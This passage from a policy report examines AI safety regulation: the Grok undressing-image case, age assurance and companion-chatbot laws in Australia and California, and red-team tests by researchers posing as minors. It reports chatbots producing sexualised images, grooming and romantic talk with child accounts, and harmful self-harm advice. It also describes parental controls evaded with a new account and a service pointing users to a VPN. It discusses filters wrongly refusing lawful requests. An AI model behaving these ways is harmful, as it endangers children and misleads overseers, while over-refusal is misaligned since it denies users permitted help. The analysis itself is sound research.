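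The case gives much clearer evidence of what was possible before the launch. Within about three weeks of releasing the feature, X had largely stopped Grok's account from carrying out the most notorious request, and rival models were already refusing similar ones. It would therefore be difficult to argue that a block on undressing real people was technically infeasible in December, or that nobody could have foreseen the need for one. The confounders that make the block's effect hard to measure do not weaken this point.

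### The regulators' cases in December 2026

The European Commission has come closest to alleging that X skipped an assessment before the launch. On 26 January 2026, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, partly to examine whether X prepared and submitted a risk assessment before deploying Grok functions with a critical impact on its risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A senior official told reporters that there were grounds to believe X had not done so (Jones, *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*, German broadcaster DW, 2026).

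This is still a suspicion. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that X was still under investigation on 1 December. If the Commission confirms it, X's breach would partly be its failure to assess the functions in advance, regardless of the eventual number of harmful images.

X's annual risk reports somewhat support the suspicion. Vergnolle examined three and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its dissemination as low risk. According to Scott and Jahangir, X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere.

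An annual report is separate from an assessment before a launch, so X could in theory have left Grok out of the report and still completed the assessment. X could also argue that Grok is a separate service belonging to xAI. Vergnolle rejects that argument after studying how the companies and products are connected, and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. The Commission has not yet settled the question. Its answer will matter to other platforms, because if Grok counts as a separate service, they could easily avoid the duty to assess an AI feature by placing it in a sister company.

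In Britain, Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January, and the case was still open at the regulator's last update on 14 October. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). These include the section 9 duty to assess risks, which also applies before a significant change. Ofcom has not found a breach. If it does, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

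Ofcom set aside the question of whether X had complied with the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content. It had found that, under certain conditions, some accounts without verified ages could reach pornography that X's age checks were meant to block. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation, so the fix is little evidence of how well Grok's safeguards work.

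The investigation also leaves out xAI, the company that makes the model, because Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Later that month, Ofcom announced an audit of Grok on X, using accounts and devices under its own control. British regulation therefore covered Grok's public replies on X but not its website and app, where AI Forensics had found the more explicit images.

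Australia was among the countries investigating Grok in January, according to TechSpot. That month eSafety asked X about the safeguards against misuse of Grok. Australian law divides the product differently from British law. Grok's account on X comes mainly under other industry codes because it is a feature of a social media service. The standalone website and app are more likely to be designated internet services, and a tool that produced sexual images of suspected minors would be hard to exclude from the high impact generative AI category. Adding photo editing to the website or app would clearly be a material change under section 24(2).

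eSafety could demand the provider's latest assessment for the website or app, but the public may never learn whether xAI prepared one or what alternatives it considered. The Commission, by contrast, made the missing assessment a public part of its case from the first day.

eSafety has since gained another power. Under the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026, it can order the removal or blocking of nudification services, as Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports. The power covers apps and websites that are "predominantly" for making fake nudes, whether by design or in practice. The word "predominantly" probably excludes a general chatbot such as Grok, even one that makes a very large number of these pictures. Bouchaud's sample illustrates the difficulty. About half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire,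 but many users were asking it questions instead of requesting images, and a bikini is not nudity. For a general-purpose service like this, a duty to choose safeguards before a change does more than a power to block websites designed for abuse.

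## Evidence on age-based settings and companion chatbots

A service can refuse all requests to undress strangers in images, because lawful users lose little by the refusal. Blocking sexual or romantic conversation for everyone is harder, since some adults want it and may lawfully have it. Providers therefore use settings that depend on who the user is. How much harmful output these settings prevent depends on how often the service recognises a child and how well the protections work for the children it recognises. A provider has to test the two separately.

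### How the settings fit together

Suppose a 14-year-old opens a companion app. Age assurance (any method of estimating or verifying her age) may keep her out. If the app admits her, it may put her in a teen mode with stricter filters and fewer characters. This mode may also stop characters from flirting with her, which a filter for explicit content would not do. After an hour, a reminder may suggest a break, or a hard limit may end the session. If she writes that she wants to die, a crisis response should interrupt the role-play and give her a helpline. Parental controls may let her mother shorten the sessions or receive an alert.

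Some safety features don't require the provider to know a user's age. A provider can offer a crisis response to everyone, since suicidal adults need a helpline too. But a teen mode won't protect a 14-year-old if the service classifies her as 20.

OpenAI tries to solve that problem by predicting age. The company began rolling out ChatGPT's age predictor widely in January 2026. It uses signals such as how old an account is and when its owner is active. Users it classifies as under 18 get the teen mode automatically, and adults who are misclassified can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

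### Measure 10.1 of the Class 2 Code

Australia's Class 2 Code relies mainly on age checks. In the February 2025 draft that eSafety published, measure 10.1 applies to high impact generative AI services rated Tier 1 for a kind of restricted material. Where technically feasible and reasonably practicable, their providers must have "appropriate age assurance measures" and access controls before anyone can use the service or generate that material. They must also test and monitor how well the checks work over time. Tier 2 providers can instead block the material for everyone, but measure 10.1 does not offer that option.

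Because a provider can check age before showing sexual material instead of before granting access to the service, a companion app could admit a 15-year-old and ask for proof of age only when the conversation turned sexual. The age check would then depend on a classifier to detect that change, so the provider would need error rates for both.

Measure 10.1 does not require a teen mode, parental controls, time limits or a crisis response. Another measure in the draft requires Tier 1 services to publish details of counselling services, but a page of safety information is a poor substitute for a helpline number in the conversation.

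The measure also addresses only part of the regulator's concern. When eSafety registered the codes, the Commissioner warned that heavy sexual use of AI companions might harm children's social and emotional development, according to a statement carried by Medianet (2025). An age check on sexual material addresses the sexual part of that warning, but it does not limit how much time a child spends with a companion that avoids sexual content.

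### The Australian provision on emotional dependence

A 2026 amendment to Australia's Digital Duty of Care Bill addresses that gap. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed it during debate on the bill, and the government supported it. The amendment would require services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October, and Parliament completed its passage on 25 November (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026). The final law covers chatbot providers and sets specific obligations towards under-18s (Telecompaper, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*, 2026).

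The Australian amendment extends the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct but does not prohibit children from using chatbots. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* (2026) therefore overstated the plan by presenting it as a ban. The article also reported critics' complaint of an "Orwellian" system of censorship. Because the amendment does not specify a setting, a provider might respond by excluding children, removing romantic personas, or turning off the memory that makes a persona seem to know its user.

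Compliance will be hard to test. "I missed you today" is harmless as a single message, so the per-message rate of harmful output could be zero on an app that a lonely teenager cannot stop using. A tester would have to follow conversations over weeks and look for patterns, such as whether the chatbot discourages the user from leaving or from confiding in friends. The word "designed" adds another difficulty because a provider can argue that dependence was accidental, although its choice of settings would be evidence for or against that claim.

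### California's companion chatbot laws

California specifies the settings in much more detail. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator that knew a user was a minor had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. An operator that never asked users' ages could largely avoid these duties.

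Adam's Law (SB 1119), which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, closes that loophole by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to protect everyone as if they were children. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for children. Memory of past conversations is off, push notifications are off, each session is limited to one hour, and total use across the operator's chatbots is limited to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults, and they must stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

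Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or claiming to be sentient. If an operator identifies a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

| Setting | Measure 10.1 (draft) | SB 243, for known minors | Adam's Law, where children are allowed |
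|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | Before access to the service or the material | None | Required, unless everyone gets the child protections |
| Teen defaults | None | None | Memory and notifications off |
| Parental controls | None | None | Required, and operators must promote them |
| Crisis response | None | Referral to a crisis service, for adults too | Referral, plus a parental alert or direct connection if the threat is imminent |
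| Time | None | Reminder every three hours | One hour a session, two hours a day |
| Sex and romance | Restricted sexual material behind the age check | Measures against explicit content | Measures against obscene material and simulated romantic interest |

Adam's Law also requires operators to assess the risks to children, and take measures that reasonably mitigate them, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A substantial modification is any update to the chatbot that "materially changes its functionality or performance". This would cover a silent model update, which is hard to classify under the DIS Standard, if the new model performs differently enough. But Adam's Law requires only reasonable mitigation, whereas section 24(2) requires the most appropriate and effective features.

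The new law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. For those six months, California would apparently have no three-hour break reminder and no one-hour limit, although the general duty to refer suicidal users to crisis services continues.

California's governor rejected an earlier bill, AB 1064, because he did not want to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", according to a California Legislature analysis. Adam's Law permits children to use companions, but it may make excluding them cheaper, because an operator that does so need only check ages and publish an account of how it checks them. An operator that instead applied the child settings to everyone would cut adults off after two hours a day until it knew they were adults.

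In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. The disagreement with supporters of age checks is partly about how often the checks fail and how many parents use the controls.

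### How accurately a service can tell who is a child

Software that estimates age from a face is too imprecise to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. In a 2024 evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found an average error of 3.1 years on visa photographs, down from 4.3 years in its 2014 test. If the errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, software with a 3.1-year average error would judge about 30% of 16-year-olds to be 18 or older.

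A provider can add a margin by accepting only people who appear to be at least 25. On the same assumptions, about 1% of 16-year-olds would pass, but about 85% of 21-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age another way. Besides the average error, a provider judging an age check needs to know how many children pass and how many adults fail at the threshold it will use, with the blurry selfies its users will send.

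Predicting age from behaviour involves the same trade-off, and the number of users affected by errors depends on how many are children. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and its predictor recognises 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would leave 10,000 children in the adult mode and put 45,000 adults in the teen mode, where they would make up a third of that mode's users. If the provider responded to the adults' complaints by making the predictor classify fewer users as minors, more children would get the adult mode. That change could raise the risk to children as much as loosening a content filter, so an Australian provider should consider whether it is material.

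California will rely heavily on a different method. Under a separate law, operating systems must collect a user's age at account set-up, then pass an age bracket to apps. Chatbot operators therefore don't each have to collect identity documents, but a wrong age entered at set-up will affect every app the child uses. For people who use a chatbot through a browser, Eichen and Leong expect operators to follow rules that the state's Attorney General has proposed, which allow facial analysis and government identification but not self-declaration.

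### What four companion providers told eSafety

In October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to the providers of Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, asking how they protected children. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises their answers, which cover July to September 2025. All four relied on users' stated ages, app store ratings or both, and none had robust age assurance. At the time, Apple's age checks applied only when a parent had turned on parental controls.

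| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Action against users below its minimum age | Permanent ban or suspension | None | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension |
| Later change | Age checks, and no chat for Australian under-18s | No free access in Australia | Withdrew from Australia | Age assurance, made or planned |

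Nomi replied that it had only seven staff, who spent time on safety but were not dedicated to it. That explains the zero, but a company's size is a weak excuse for leaving out a helpline message, which needs little more than a word detector and a paragraph of text.

Character.AI had the most complete set of age-based settings. Its under-18 mode had stricter classifiers, fewer characters, parental controls and a notification after an hour. But a child who claimed to be an adult would have received the adult mode. Chai and Chub AI let users turn adult material on and off, so any child who gained access could turn it on.

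Chub AI provides an example of a weak access control. From July 2025 it blocked explicit companions in Australia, but users who searched for some of them saw a message explaining that the law restricted the content and suggesting that they use a VPN, which could get round the block by disguising their location.

The regulator also asked for the error rate of each tool the companies used to detect harmful material. Chub AI had none, and Nomi no longer recorded some rates and did not know others. Chai described its rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said that its monitoring methods, which included measures of precision and recall, did not translate into a single error rate. Companies that cannot say how often a filter fails cannot determine which filter is most effective before a material change.

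The companies supplied these accounts themselves, and eSafety did not judge how well their tools worked. The accounts are better evidence that safeguards were missing than that existing ones worked, since a company has little reason to invent a gap. eSafety concluded that the companion chatbots were failing to protect Australian children from sexually explicit content.

The later changes are substantial, though the notices may not have caused all of them. Chub AI left on 1 October, about two weeks before the formal notices. Chai reported that it offered no free access as of 8 March 2026, the day before the Class 2 Code took effect. Subscribers could still use the app, and paying for a subscription does not prove the user's age.

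Companion apps account for only part of children's emotional use of chatbots. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. More than half of those who had used either had done so for purposes such as getting advice about a situation or talking about their feelings. Rules that cover only products marketed as companions would therefore miss many of these conversations. California's definition of a companion chatbot is wider because it depends on whether a chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship.

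### Tests by researchers posing as minors

The ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative report *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a test of Character.AI's protections for children who gave their true age. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and talked to 50 of the service's chatbots for a total of 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. The largest category was grooming or sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions.

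Character.AI said it could not comment on the test design because the groups had not consulted it, and pointed to its investment in safety. The researchers were looking for failures, and a count per hour does not show what share of the output was harmful. But the service had been told that these users were children, so a mistake about their age cannot explain the results. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. That removes the kind of conversation the researchers tested, but only for children whom the age check identifies as under 18.

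CCDH, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by setting up accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds and writing 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface. In *Fake Friend* (2025), CCDH rated 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. OpenAI replied that it was working on better ways to detect distress and respond in sensitive situations. Requests through the interface do not include a ChatGPT account's age, so the 53% measures the model's general behaviour and cannot show whether a teen mode works.

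After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, CCDH ran a similar comparison. For *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), it sent 120 prompts to each model and rated 43% of GPT-4o's answers harmful, compared with 53% of GPT-5's. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The test is therefore better evidence against a large improvement than for a decline. OpenAI objected that CCDH had again used the programming interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the test did not reflect an update in early October.

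OpenAI tested that update itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. This design is more useful because it repeats one test before and after a change, but OpenAI chose the conversations and defined success. The test also measured an improvement for all users, not the effect of a setting for minors, and OpenAI has since replaced both versions.

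In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster and colleagues (2025) found that companion apps responded much worse than general assistants to simulated teenage emergencies involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Across the 25 chatbots tested, general assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companion apps, and referred the user to help 73% of the time, compared with 11%. Similarly, eSafety learned from the companies that three of the four companion providers did not refer users to help even when they detected self-harm.

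### Parental controls

Parental controls work only if families set them up and children do not bypass them. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls for ChatGPT that let parents link a teenager's account, set quiet hours and turn off memory. Fowler, a technology columnist, tested them for *The Washington Post* that autumn and got around them within minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Age prediction may later move such an account into teen mode, but that would not link it to the parent's account.

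Figures from social media suggest that few families would use optional controls. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million teenagers in the United States used Snapchat and that around 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Take-up could be higher for companion chatbots, because parents may worry more about them than about Snapchat, but a provider would be unwise to assume this.

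Low take-up is a problem for Ambrose's preference for parental controls, at least where the controls are off by default. Adam's Law avoids this by applying protective settings until a parent relaxes them, so low take-up leaves most children with the stricter version. It also requires operators to test, by January 2028 and every two years afterwards, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. OpenAI is poorly placed to call the general approach unworkable, because a California State Assembly analysis traces the bill's framework to a ballot initiative that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had pursued and then halted.

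### Safer answers and better outcomes

All these tests measure what chatbots produce or which settings they have, so even a good score on crisis referrals does not show whether young people are better off. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, a test that scored only referrals would have recorded those responses as successes.

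In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice, for four weeks, and asked about loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and dependence. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. The experiment also included no teenagers and did not test a safety setting, so it only weakly supports a two-hour limit for teenagers.

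Operators could get better evidence before July 2027 by introducing the one-hour session limit to a random half of their teenage users a few months early, then comparing the two groups' sleep, loneliness and time with friends. The audits under Adam's Law are unlikely to provide this evidence, because they check whether an operator has the required controls and follows them. The Attorney General can obtain an audit report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

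## Whether safer services reduce harm overall, and at what cost

A safeguard can make a chatbot's answers safer without improving its users' lives, and it can make one service safer without reducing harm across all of them. The case for duties such as section 24(2) of the DIS Standard therefore needs more than evidence that filters work. It rests on four claims:

1. An assessment before a material change finds risks that the provider would otherwise miss.
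2. Providers then choose effective safeguards and not merely cheap ones.
3. Less harmful output from regulated services means less harm in total.
4. The gain justifies the cost.

### Finding risks before a change

Testing can find problems that average scores do not show. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, showed that it was weak on drug-related requests. But Anthropic sells its models worldwide and would probably have run those tests without an Australian rule. A legal duty should matter more for companies that do not test voluntarily. eSafety's *Impact Analysis* (2024), which made the case for the DIS Standard, argued that voluntary steps had not been enough and that some companies were not taking basic safety measures.

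The companion chatbot providers that eSafety questioned in 2025 seem to fit that description, since some could not give error rates for their filters. Yet their answers covered July to September 2025, more than six months after the DIS Standard took effect. Section 24(2) may not have applied to all of them, but the rule had not led the providers without error rates to measure how well their filters worked.

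In some of the worst cases, providers already knew the risk. According to eSafety, one provider of nudify services advertised that users could undress "any girl" and offered an option for "schoolgirl" images. That company would have learned nothing new from an assessment, so any benefit from section 24(2) would have to come from the duty to adopt safeguards.

Assessments should therefore help most when a provider does not intend harm but has not checked for it, such as when it replaces the model behind a chatbot. DIGI (2024), an industry association whose founding members include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, proposed a narrower rule, under which services in predefined categories would reassess their risk only when a change would move them to a different category. That would save work, but a new model could be much worse than the old one at refusing requests for abuse images without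 changing the service's category.

### Choosing effective safeguards

A provider that knows about a risk may still prefer a cheap safeguard. In July 2026, eSafety reported that many platforms had declined to fix serious gaps in their defences against sexual extortion, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). One available technology, language analysis, can recognise the well-known scripts offenders use to coerce victims. The report did not concern generative AI, but it is evidence that companies sometimes leave out protections for reasons other than technical difficulty.

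Penalties are supposed to change that choice. A company that breaches the DIS Standard risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but eSafety has usually started with milder measures. It allowed a grace period until June 2025, then set up an enforcement taskforce. By January 2026 it had issued two formal warnings for breaches of its industry standards, one of them under the DIS Standard, according to its internal brief *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026).

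The warning under the DIS Standard went to the British-based provider of the nudify services on 2 September 2025. eSafety found that the services lacked appropriate safeguards against the creation of child sexual exploitation material. That finding is closer to section 22's duty to prevent such output than to the duty to choose features before a change. The other warning went to OmeTV, an app that pairs strangers for video chats, under a companion standard for communication services. That warning did concern safety features and settings, including measures to stop adults from contacting children.

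A warning costs a company nothing directly. If a provider thinks it has a 1% chance of ending up in court, and that a court would order a tenth of the A$49.5 million maximum penalty, its expected penalty is A$49,500. That may be less than the price of a good classifier and the staff to run it. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* reports a real penalty, but it was for posting images, not for running the service that made them.

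Both warnings nevertheless changed what the companies did. The nudify provider withdrew from Australia. Apple and Google removed OmeTV from their app stores after eSafety reminded them of their own duties, and OmeTV's owner then blocked Australian users. A small foreign company may worry more about losing a market or a place in an app store than about a penalty that an Australian court would struggle to collect. But neither company found the most effective safeguard and stayed in Australia, the outcome section 24(2) is meant to achieve.

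A better test is eSafety's investigation into whether xAI complied with the DIS Standard, which began in January 2026 after reports that Grok may have been used to create child sexual exploitation material. Grok has many lawful uses, and xAI has more reason than a nudify provider to improve its product instead of leaving Australia. eSafety had seven formal investigations open under the codes and standards in January 2026. It cannot ban a service itself, but it can ask the Federal Court to stop one from operating in Australia if the provider has broken the rules twice and the service poses a significant risk to community safety.

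The penalties will soon be much larger. Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that companies in breach of the new digital duty of care will face fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue. Individuals and groups will also be able to sue. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted by So, argues that regulators' fines may not be enough to change the largest companies, and that private lawsuits create more direct accountability. Lawsuits could also reveal assessments that eSafety normally keeps confidential.

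However, these penalties will enforce a different duty. The draft law, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), included a schedule repealing the industry codes and standards, and Stan reports that the law as passed replaces them. The duty of care takes effect in about a year. Unless the new rules include something similar to section 24(2), providers will face tougher penalties but have less precise requirements for what to do before a change.

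### Whether harm moves elsewhere

If one service refuses a request, the user may give up or try another service. The effect on total harm depends on which of these happens. Let *s* be the share of harmful output that comes from regulated services, *e* the share of it that their new safeguards stop, and *d* the share of the stopped output that users then get elsewhere. The total falls by

*s* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

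Suppose regulated services make 60% of harmful images, safeguards stop 80% of those, and users get half of the stopped images elsewhere. The total number of harmful images then falls by 24%, even though regulated services make 80% fewer.

The best Australian evidence on *d* comes from nudify services. eSafety acted against the first provider under the DIS Standard and against later providers under the age-restricted material codes, which include the Class 2 Code.

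| Period | eSafety's action | Australian traffic a month | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | Formal warning | About 100,000 visits | Withdrew three services, which later returned under a new owner with age checks |
| May to June 2026 | Direction to comply | Nearly 40,000 visits in March, then 50,000 | Withdrew, as did two associated services, until age checks are in place |
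| June 2026 | Direction to comply | No figure given | Promised to comply within three weeks |

When the first provider withdrew, eSafety expected a "tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren falling victim. In May 2026, eSafety (2026) reported that Australian traffic to a rival service, run from Argentina, had risen sharply over the previous six months. The rival appears to be the service that withdrew in June. The timing is consistent with some users moving to it from the first provider, but eSafety did not draw that conclusion, and the rival may have grown for other reasons.

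Even if all of the rival's 40,000 visits in March came from people who had used the closed services, they would replace only 40% of the lost traffic. Total displacement could be higher, because other users may have gone to smaller sites, downloaded an app or disguised their location. The comparison is also rough, because eSafety has described the 100,000 figure for lost traffic both as visitors to two services and as visits to three, and visits don't measure how many images people made.

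By June 2026, the seven most widely used nudify services had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. A user who leaves one large service should now find it harder to reach another. The Commissioner argues that regulators must "keep adding friction", and eSafety is examining whether app stores and search engines are meeting their obligations.

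Friction should work best on people who are not very determined. Some of the users were schoolchildren who used free websites to make images of classmates, and a blocked page may be enough to stop a teenager acting on impulse. It will do much less to stop an adult who collects abuse images and is willing to learn how to run a model at home.

Age checks can stop a 15-year-old from using a nudify service, but not an adult from uploading a photograph of a 15-year-old. Preventing that would require a safeguard on the images themselves. eSafety says the relaunched services have additional safety measures, including mandatory age checks, but age checks alone would not fix the failure that led to its original warning.

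Figures on victims cannot yet show whether safer services reduce harm overall. eSafety received 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images in roughly the second half of 2025, up from 25 a year earlier. But most of that period came before the first withdrawal, and a campaign about deepfakes in schools can increase reports even if abuse does not rise. Monthly figures for Australian traffic to all known nudify services, published alongside reports from schools, would be more informative than each service's traffic just before it closed.

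Open-weight models are the hardest part of the problem. eSafety found that Australians had downloaded models from hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children and survivors of abuse. These confirmed cases do not establish what share of AI-made abuse images comes from downloaded models. If that share is large, even perfect safeguards on public services would have a limited effect on the total.

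After eSafety raised its concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps against this misuse, and it must now act if it learns of a breach. The change may keep some dangerous models off a popular site, but it does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. The experiments on filtering out biological weapons knowledge suggest that safeguards in a model's training remain in downloaded copies, but these safeguards can affect only models that developers have yet to release.

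Investigators can be worse off when offenders move from public services to models on their home computers. A public service can detect and report abuse images that users upload, as Google does, and offenders who move avoid that risk. This is a reason to combine refusals with detection and reporting, but it is a weak argument for letting public services make the images.

The objection is much weaker for people who never wanted harmful output. If a distressed teenager asks a chatbot an innocent question, a safeguard that stops it from answering with advice on self-harm is unlikely to send the teenager elsewhere to look for that advice. The third claim is therefore strongest for accidental harm and impulsive misuse, and weakest for determined offenders, who may cause some of the most serious harm.

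### What the duties cost

eSafety (2024) estimated that the DIS Standard and its companion standard would together cost Australian businesses A$21 million a year. The government's estimate for the broader duty of care is only A$1.408 million a year, averaged over ten years, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). One possible reason is that the new duty replaces existing rules, so many businesses will already have the necessary systems. But a broader law with an estimated cost one-fifteenth as large is a warning against relying heavily on either figure.

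*The Online Safety Act* (2024), an impact assessment by the UK's technology department (DSIT), estimated that the Act would cost business a net £280 million a year. A companion study, *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024), estimated that the Act would have to prevent 1.3% of online harms to cover its cost to business and government. This estimate does not show that the Act meets that seemingly low threshold, and it depends on how much money officials think each harm is worth.

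The same method applies to the Australian figure. If preventing one serious case of abuse is worth A$200,000, the two standards have to prevent 105 cases a year to cover A$21 million, or 420 if it is worth A$50,000.

Filters also burden lawful users by wrongly refusing some of their requests. In the earlier worked example, the photo-editing service's two filters together stopped 9,625 harmful images a month and wrongly refused 49,950 lawful requests, assuming their misses were independent. If each wrongful refusal costs a user A$1 in time and annoyance, the cost is about A$5 per harmful image stopped. If half of those images then appear elsewhere, it rises to about A$10 per image prevented. Few people would object to that cost for preventing an image of child abuse. The same cost is harder to defend for borderline writing about crime or drugs, where the harm is smaller and a refusal may block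 a novelist or a nurse.

### What industry objected to and what changed

The two main industry submissions on the draft standard, in January 2024, disputed who should bear the duties and how much they would cost. DIGI asked eSafety to remove the requirements for high impact generative AI services and model platforms for now. It argued that regulation should focus on the "application layer", meaning the finished product that people use, because companies can best control harmful output there.

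Communications Alliance (2024), the main industry body for Australian communications companies, supported DIGI's submission but saw a difficulty with this approach, because a company that offers an AI product often buys the technology from someone else and cannot modify it. Its example was a business service such as Microsoft's Copilot, where it said the "real provider" of the AI has control. A duty on the finished product would fall on some companies that cannot change the model, while a duty on the model's developer would fall on a company that does not control how others use it.

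Communications Alliance also considered the rules premature because the government was still developing a wider approach to AI. It warned that even industry experts who had helped draft the earlier codes struggled to understand the standards. eSafety chose not to wait because companies had already spent 18 months developing codes, and it had rejected the one for these services.

The consultation did change the final text, as eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) explains.

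| Objection or request | Final standard |
|---|---|
| It was unclear whether a service with good controls still counted as high impact | The definition excludes services whose controls make high impact output unlikely |
| Developers who supply models to businesses should have fewer duties | Enterprise services are in Tier 3, with no duties of their own |
| Platforms cannot control models after people download them | Section 24 and several other duties no longer apply to model platforms |
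| Some duties were disproportionate | "Appropriate" measures must be proportionate to the risk |
| A test based on a service's functions was confusing | The service's predominant purpose determines which rules apply |
| Remove the generative AI categories for now | Not adopted |
| Reassess only when a change alters the service's category | Not adopted |

Industry won substantial concessions, which led directly to some of the gaps in section 24(2), such as the exemption for model platforms. eSafety limited the duties on upstream developers partly to wait for broader AI regulation, which was close to what industry had asked for.

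Other changes added obligations. eSafety introduced the notification duty in section 33 and now requires compliance reports to include the number of complaints about a provider's compliance. Communications Alliance had said that companies might need 12 months or longer to prepare. The standard took effect six months after registration, but the grace period gave companies about a year before enforcement began in earnest.

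### Free expression and small developers

The free-speech objection mostly concerns the Digital Duty of Care Act, because it also covers some lawful material, whereas the DIS Standard covers class 1A and 1B material. In the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill*, the opposition said the draft would give politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech" and had inadequate safeguards for journalism. The law firm Mallesons, in *Digital duty of care* (2026), also raised a possible chilling effect, in which companies or users avoid lawful expression for fear of breaking the rules.

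Johnson and Ambrose (2026) made related criticisms on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*. They argued that the definitions were too broad, the enforcement powers threatened encryption, and a right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits. They wanted rules that targeted demonstrable harms and gave companies clear obligations.

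The communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that the law was "not about disagreeing with feminism or about expressing an opinion" but about protecting children from material that promotes hatred of women and violence. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined the bill's provisions on "excluded material", including how they would affect public health, public interest and religious material. Such exclusions help most if they are clear enough for a company to apply quickly.

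eSafety rejected the warning about free speech and pointed out that internet companies rely on engagement to make money, as iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reports. This is a fair reply for social media, where removing popular posts costs a company attention and advertising. It is less convincing for a chatbot. One refused request costs the provider very little, while one harmful answer could contribute to a fine of 5% of its revenue, so a cautious company has good reason to refuse too much. The government itself acknowledged that services might moderate content more strictly than it intended, and promised guidance to prevent this.

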